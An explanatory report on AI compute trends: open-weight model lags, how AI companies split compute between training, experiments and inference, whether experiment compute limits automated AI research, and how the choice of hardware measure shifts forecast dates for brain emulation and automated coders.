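People who only need to use a capable model can get one that is months behind the best. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some tasks, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a visual test based on assembling furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show because open models do worse on private ones, which would make the average lag nearly eight months.

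The largest open-weight models still need expensive machines, but smaller ones bring frontier performance to consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at six to twelve months for a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs less than $2,500. According to that analysis, the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. For people who pay a company to run the model, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

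The lag is much shorter for using a model than for training one because someone else has already done the training. A model with 40 billion parameters is about the largest that fits on an RTX 5090. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training takes three times as much per token, so training the model on ten trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 150 years on four A100s.

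Which lag matters to a forecaster depends on what remains to be discovered. If the missing advances are better ways to prompt, adapt or combine existing models, academics can work on them with systems only months behind the best. If they are new designs that need pretraining, most academics can test them only in small models and must rely on a company or a national machine for larger tests. The short lag also depends on companies continuing to publish the leading open-weight models, because universities can't train replacements.

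## Compute for experiments inside AI companies

AI companies can test ideas at scales that universities cannot reach, but their researchers get only part of the chips. A company also needs chips for the final training runs of its released models and for inference, which means running trained models to answer users. Researchers use the rest to compare designs, make small trial runs, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Only some of this is experiment compute in the strict sense, but companies rarely publish a more precise breakdown.

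### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI split its compute in 2024. OpenAI owned almost no AI chips that year, so its cloud bills covered nearly all the compute it used. Press reports of documents shown to investors put the costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training, so Epoch added the two and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

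Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Epoch estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
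| Experiments and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals are uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the finding that final runs were a small share of R&D spending does not depend much on Epoch's assumptions. Their share would be 8% instead of 10% if OpenAI had spread its research cost over three years, and 20% if the final runs had cost twice Epoch's estimate.

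Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share is 12.2%. Denain and Wu had thought that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but three companies are too few to test this.

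These are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Even so, a developer seems to need an R&D budget roughly five to ten times the cost of its final runs. This helps explain the tenfold gap that Pilz and colleagues found between the largest company machines and the largest training runs.

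OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that R&D and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. R&D had a smaller share than in 2024, but OpenAI's total capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, so R&D capacity roughly tripled at those shares.

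AI companies have more recently begun using compute to run AI agents that write code for their own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small.

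### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Before most of these figures came out, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected how a leading company would divide its compute through the end of 2027. The forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. Dean measures hardware in H100-equivalents, adjusting for number length as Epoch's price series does, and leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. For the compute that runs AI researchers, Dean uses memory bandwidth instead, because a chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each step of the text it generates.

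Dean assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that manufacturers would make 1.65 times as many, with production limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory. Together, these would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
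|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

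By these figures, compute for experiments would grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027. Dean expected experiments to become the scarce input once AI systems did most of the research, which is also why the share of compute for running AI researchers stays at 6%. In early 2027 that share would already be enough to run about 300,000 copies, and running more would take chips from the experiments they need.

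Dean's forecast of total compute has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected the leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which is about what OpenAI's year-end figures imply. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold that year, faster than Dean's long-run rate. For 2026, Dean forecast compute costs of $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion.

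Dean's figures for how compute is divided have held up less well. Dean expected the share for serving users to fall to 30% in 2025, but it rose to about half. Dean's figure of 40% for training runs in 2024 is also far above Epoch's 7%. Dean's category is broader, since it isn't limited to runs that produced released models, but even the supporting example uses only 22% of the year's compute, with 100,000 H100s running for four months of pretraining and two and a half months of reinforcement learning.

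Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the 4% for experiments was probably much too low. This also affects the later years, because if experiments already took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, their share can't grow ninefold. A company that wants to run many more experiments will then have to get almost all the extra compute from new chips.

### Compute per researcher

Dean uses a round figure of 1,000 employees for OpenAI in 2024, so the forecast's 10,000 H100s for experiments come to 10 per person. Epoch's spending shares suggest about 140 per person, counting all R&D except final training runs. A typical academic's four A100s are equivalent to 1.26 H100s, so the average OpenAI employee had between 8 and 110 times as much computing power. Both figures are above the fivefold gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found in papers from 2021, though the gap may have grown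 since then.

It is less clear whether compute per researcher is still rising. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI's total compute grew faster, at about fourfold a year. But its R&D compute only about tripled in 2025, so R&D compute per employee may have risen by half or not at all. The staff figures include salespeople and managers, so the trend for researchers alone could differ.

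Researchers also now direct a good deal of compute through agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour per H100, $600 a day pays for about 11 H100s around the clock, and $7,000 pays for about 124. The agents use fewer chips than that if OpenAI's prices include a profit.

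### Why experiments could limit automated research

Experiment compute matters most to forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could accelerate greatly once AI systems do this research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would then find better algorithms. In the crossing-date formula, this would shorten the time it takes for the hardware requirement to halve. But researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and automating the research doesn't supply those chips.

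Economists describe such cases with a production function, the kind of formula Hanson had asked Moravec for. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per worker. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

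Suppose that K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and that AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. At an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or about 4.3. The difference grows as labour increases:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
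| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling proportional to K. The company can raise this ceiling only by getting more chips for experiments, not by adding labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a feedback loop with fixed hardware. They assume that algorithms improve at the rate

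dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how earlier progress affects later discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, L grows with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Growth then becomes explosive under the following conditions:

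- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ > 1
- if σ is exactly 1, when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1
- if σ is below 1, when φ > 1

In the last case, the ceiling limits what extra researchers can add, so progress would accelerate only if earlier discoveries made later ones much easier. If they did, human researchers alone could have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Estimating the elasticity

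Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business-data provider, and do not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

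The first version of the model measures research compute in FLOP. FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour could replace compute fairly easily.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It measures K as the number of such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

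The two versions give different results because they use different prices for compute. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price per FLOP fell, and by that measure the growing share suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But models grew faster than FLOP got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they probably couldn't easily replace it with labour.

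The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. The error would not affect the elasticity if it were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

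The first estimate is also uncertain. If FLOP were the right measure of K, accounting for model size should have made no difference, but it changed the result completely. A different way of calculating compute prices also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research effort. These data give little reason to prefer either answer.

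### Can researchers work around the limit?

Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI, so it pointed to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, calculates that at this value research could become at most about six times as fast if compute stayed fixed and labour and compute had equal weights. He has heard of estimates for other parts of the economy that convert to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit research to between 2 and 100 times its original speed.

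Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. For a company that minimises costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending, and salaries have been only about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the sixfold ceiling falls to about threefold. Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling, ten times the labour would then raise research effort only 2.2-fold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes from a similar calculation that compute bottlenecks cut the returns to research about threefold, to below the level needed for progress to accelerate.

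Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The manufacturing studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by many powers of ten. Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, possibly because firms have time to reorganise production around the labour and capital they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in days. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't show what the correct figure is.

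He also argues that AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of only eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That gain alone would reach the sixfold ceiling.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much compute for the same result, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms do not let fixed hardware run more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did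 not slow.

That is some evidence that small experiments are often enough. But companies were also hiring quickly during that decade, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments. OpenAI's mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also shows that small experiments can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough. In that case, progress would eventually stop if training compute stayed fixed, no matter how many good algorithms researchers found.

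AI researchers can also make existing chips do more. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model achieved several efficiency gains autonomously, and Whitfill and Wu mention a DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. These gains free chips for experiments, but some have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at and progress then depends on the remaining parts.

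Davidson finally argues that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that companies could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

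Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that, in simulations with fixed compute, AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach thirty times without a major change of paradigm. AI 2027 assumes a much larger speed-up. Dean's supplement has AI multiplying the pace of AI research by 4 in early 2027 and by 2,000 at the end of the year. In the CES formula with equal weights, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if the elasticity is above about 0.92.

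### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid having to know the elasticity of substitution. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they ask how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. It occurs when

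(return to research) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1

The return to research is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Capabilities are measured on Epoch's index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the acceleration going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

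They estimate the actual productivity gain per point from Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which was not yet enough for progress to sustain itself.

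The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2–4% per point. Research effort also rises less than staff productivity because it depends on experiments too. But Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points would hide.

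The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If that estimate is used and the growth of research effort stays at threefold, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Anthropic's 9% would then exceed the threshold. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

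A shortage of compute for experiments weakens the effect of capabilities on research effort. If better AI researchers have to wait for chips, an extra point on the index adds less to that effort. Some models leave this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies only when AI can replace human researchers, and notes that its results do not cover cases where a shortage of compute for experiments or training prevents an explosion.

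Better data could settle much of the dispute. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

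## How far the choice of measure moves the predicted date

The clearest direct comparison of two hardware trends comes from research on brain emulation, copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power an emulation would need at different levels of detail and gives two dates for when $1 million would buy it, one based on ordinary computers and one on supercomputers.

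A spiking neural network, which models the signals between neurons but not the electrical activity inside each cell, would require an estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The commodity-computer trend reaches that level in 2042 and the supercomputer trend in 2019, a difference of 23 years. Modelling the electrical activity inside each cell as well would require an estimated 10²² FLOP/s, which the two trends reach in 2068 and 2033 respectively, a difference of 35 years.

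### The two trends behind the 2008 dates

Sandberg and Bostrom based the commodity trend on McCallum's list of computer speeds and prices. MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. FLOP/s rose slightly more slowly than MIPS, so they assumed a tenfold gain every 6.4 years, or a doubling every 23 months. For supercomputers they used the TOP500 list, where Linpack speeds rose tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008, or doubled every 13 months.

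TOP500 does not publish prices. To get a price trend, Sandberg and Bostrom started from one machine, Roadrunner, which ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $100 million, and assumed that speed per dollar would grow as fast as speed. This treats any growth in supercomputer budgets as a fall in the price of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom put the uncertainty in their price estimate at tenfold or more.

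The supercomputer column also seems to contain a mistake. By the report's formula, $1 million bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2008 and would not buy about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s until 2026. The formula gives the published date of 2019 for a $100 million machine, and the column's other dates also fit that budget. The next table adds the formula's dates for $1 million.

| Level of detail | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Commodity trend, $1 million | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, $1 million (recalculated) |
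|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Chemical processes in cells | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

About seven of the 23 years between the published dates for a spiking network therefore come from comparing different budgets, and the other 16 come from the difference between the trends. With equal budgets, the gap grows from eight years at the lowest requirement to 35 at the highest, because each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 6.4 years on one trend and 3.7 on the other.

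Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. That conclusion depends on the supercomputer trend. The corrected date of 2041 is still before mid-century, but the commodity trend puts the date at 2068.

So far, prices have fallen at a rate between the two trends. At AI Impacts' 2017 figure of $3 per billion FLOP/s, $1 million bought about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of supercomputer, roughly four times what the commodity formula gives for that year and an eighth of what the supercomputer formula gives. The supercomputer record passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, three years later than the published prediction. The commodity dates were far too late for programs that suit graphics cards. In 2022, twelve RTX 4090s cost $19,000 in total and had a combined rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would have cost $1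 million in 2023 under the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that cheap graphics hardware could bring a gain of several orders of magnitude if emulation could use it.

Grace applied a third trend to the same requirements in 2015. She estimated that running a spiking network cost $100,000 an hour and that prices fell tenfold every four years, so it would cost $100 an hour, about as much as a well-paid person, in 2027. The electrophysiological model would reach that price in 2043. AI Impacts later measured a tenfold fall in about 12 years for graphics processors, which would move the 2027 date to 2051. Epoch AI's rate for recent AI chips would move it to 2032. The choice of price trend alone therefore shifts the date by up to 24 years, with the same requirement, starting price and budget.

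### One requirement, five machines

The next table repeats the exercise with current figures, starting in November 2026 and applying the crossing-date formula to five measures. The three requirements are 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the electrophysiology level.

| Measure | Level in November 2026 (FLOP/s) | Doubling time | Reaches 10¹⁸ | Reaches 10¹⁹ | Reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 9 months | passed | passed | 2028 |
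| Linpack record | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 31 months | 2022 | 2032 | 2058 |
| $100 million of AI hardware | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 21 months | passed | 2028 | 2045 |
| $1 million of AI hardware | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 21 months | 2034 | 2039 | 2057 |
| Typical academic researcher's machine | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 months | 2038 | 2042 | 2056 |

The first row combines Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 with the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI machines. The two budget rows start from the price of the original Colossus, $7 billion for 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, and use Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in price-performance. The last row takes the median hardware in language-processing papers from 2025 and extends its growth to the present. All the levels are peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic except the Linpack record, which is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

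For a requirement of 10¹⁸, the predicted dates for the Linpack record and the typical researcher's machine are 16 years apart, well over the decade that Bostrom allowed for researchers to catch up. Raising the requirement tenfold delays the date by about four years for the researcher's machine, six for a fixed budget and nine for the Linpack record. The choice of measure therefore matters more than a tenfold error in the requirement. On the $1 million row, the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 600 to move the date by 16 years.

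But forecasters disagree about the requirement by more than that. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000, which moves the predicted date by 23 years on the same row. For someone who accepts the whole range, narrowing it would reduce the uncertainty in the date more than choosing between the Linpack record and the researcher's machine.

The order of the measures changes at the highest requirement, 10²². In the 1990s the supercomputer record gave the earliest dates, but it now grows so slowly that it reaches 10²² last, two years after the typical researcher's machine. That gap is too small to be meaningful after a 30-year extrapolation, but the supercomputer record does lose its lead if present growth rates last.

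These growth rates may not last, especially for the researcher. The researcher's computing power doubles every 16 months, which is faster than prices are falling, so part of the growth comes from larger budgets. If that continued, the typical researcher's machine would cost more than $1 million by 2056. With a constant budget, it would reach 10²² in 2064 instead. The date in the first row is less sensitive to the growth rate because only 2.7 doublings remain. Using the 11-month doubling implied by known building plans moves that date only from late 2028 to the middle of 2029.

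### If compute grows more slowly

Forecasts based on training compute depend on spending as well as prices, and Cotra's inputs allow a rough estimate of how much each matters. If developers have reached her spending ceiling by her median date of 2052, further progress comes from compute per dollar, which doubles every 2.5 years, and from better algorithms, which halve the compute required about as often. Together they close the gap between the compute developers can afford and the compute required by 0.8 doublings a year. A spending ceiling ten times lower would leave 3.3 more doublings to close and delay the median by about four years. If compute per dollar doubled every 21 months rather than every 2.5 years, the median would come about six years earlier.

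This calculation ignores the flattening of her curves, so it only roughly indicates the size of the two effects. Both are smaller than the effect of her assumption about algorithms, which moved the predicted date by nine years in Scott Alexander's simplified version of her forecast.

#### Task horizons and compute

More recent work tests how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, a measure of AI's abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while companies' compute also grew exponentially.

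Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute drives the horizon in two ways. Training compute makes each model more capable, and experiment compute leads to better algorithms. After a short adjustment period, the growth rates satisfy

horizon growth = γ × [training compute growth + (λ/β) × experiment compute growth]

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experiment compute, after accounting for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β) times that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

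Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.89. To check whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and about 95% once they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

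They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the model, this slowdown moves the date when AI can complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The data give weak evidence that γ falls as compute grows. If it does, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

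The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, so it rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers working on fixed hardware. If human researchers are added as an input, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

A bigger problem is that the horizon has recently grown faster than the model predicts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. With a multiplier of 0.89, that would take about a tenfold annual increase in compute, but OpenAI's R&D compute only about tripled in 2025. Something other than the amount of compute, perhaps reinforcement learning, seems to have contributed. If so, and if that other source of growth continues, a compute slowdown would cause shorter delays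 than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

#### A model that already assumes slower growth

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, includes a slowdown from the start. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth gradually falls from twofold to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute, the product of hardware C and software efficiency S:

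f / (1 − f) = (CS / E)ᵛ

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation spreads as effective compute rises. Compute is also an input to the research that improves S. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the predicted date depends most on how fast software improvements become harder to find and how quickly greater capability leads to automation. Even a high value for the first parameter moves the median date only to 2034. But all the simulations use the same path for compute, so the analysis does not show how a different path would change the date.

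With Kwa's middle values, AI could automate about 37% of tasks at the start of 2026, and reaching 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. In a simplified calculation where hardware keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, this takes 5.7 years. If hardware stopped growing and software kept its pace, it would take nine years. The full model would give different figures, because automation speeds up software research and a lack of new chips slows it down. Still, hardware supplies only a little over a third of the initial growth in effective compute, which limits how far a change in hardware growth can move the date.

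Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his example of a stall, growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, no new architectures appear, and there are no useful new ways to spend resources, since slower compute growth alone would not be enough.

#### Ord's expectation of slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about what further scaling can achieve. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and could then afford roughly another tenfold increase.

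The second tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes far more compute than the first. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, the first increase multiplies the total compute for a training run by 1.8, and the second multiplies it by 5.5. After that, a slowdown in compute growth would have its full effect.

Ord also pointed out that reinforcement learning mainly helps with tasks whose results can be checked automatically, so benchmarks may overstate how much models have improved on other tasks. Letting models compute for longer when answering can also keep scores rising, but the cost grows rapidly. His prediction allows for undiscovered ways of scaling, and as of November 2026 it was too early to test. If he is right, a forecaster who extrapolates the fast growth of 2024–2026 will predict too early a date, even if companies build every data centre they have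 planned.

### Forecasts that start from AI's performance

The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizon instead of the brain to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded the horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required at 80% reliability from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

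Besides that threshold, the forecaster has to guess whether each further doubling of the horizon will take more or less effort than the last. According to METR, changing the parameter for this guess could move the AI Futures model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is wider than the 16-year gap at 10¹⁸ between the Linpack record and the researcher's machine. Replacing the brain estimate has therefore not removed the uncertainty about the requirement.

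In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to set the requirement. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

The simple version of the uplift method replaces computing power in the crossing-date formula with the excess of uplift over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. If uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the date would be a year later. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as the AI Futures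 Project calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited support because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

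#### Where compute still matters

In the full model, each method sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The date also depends on how fast effective compute grows, which depends on chips, human labour and algorithms. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and labour will slow over time. This pushes the later dates in the forecast further out, because if AI has not arrived while growth is fast, each remaining doubling of effective compute takes longer.

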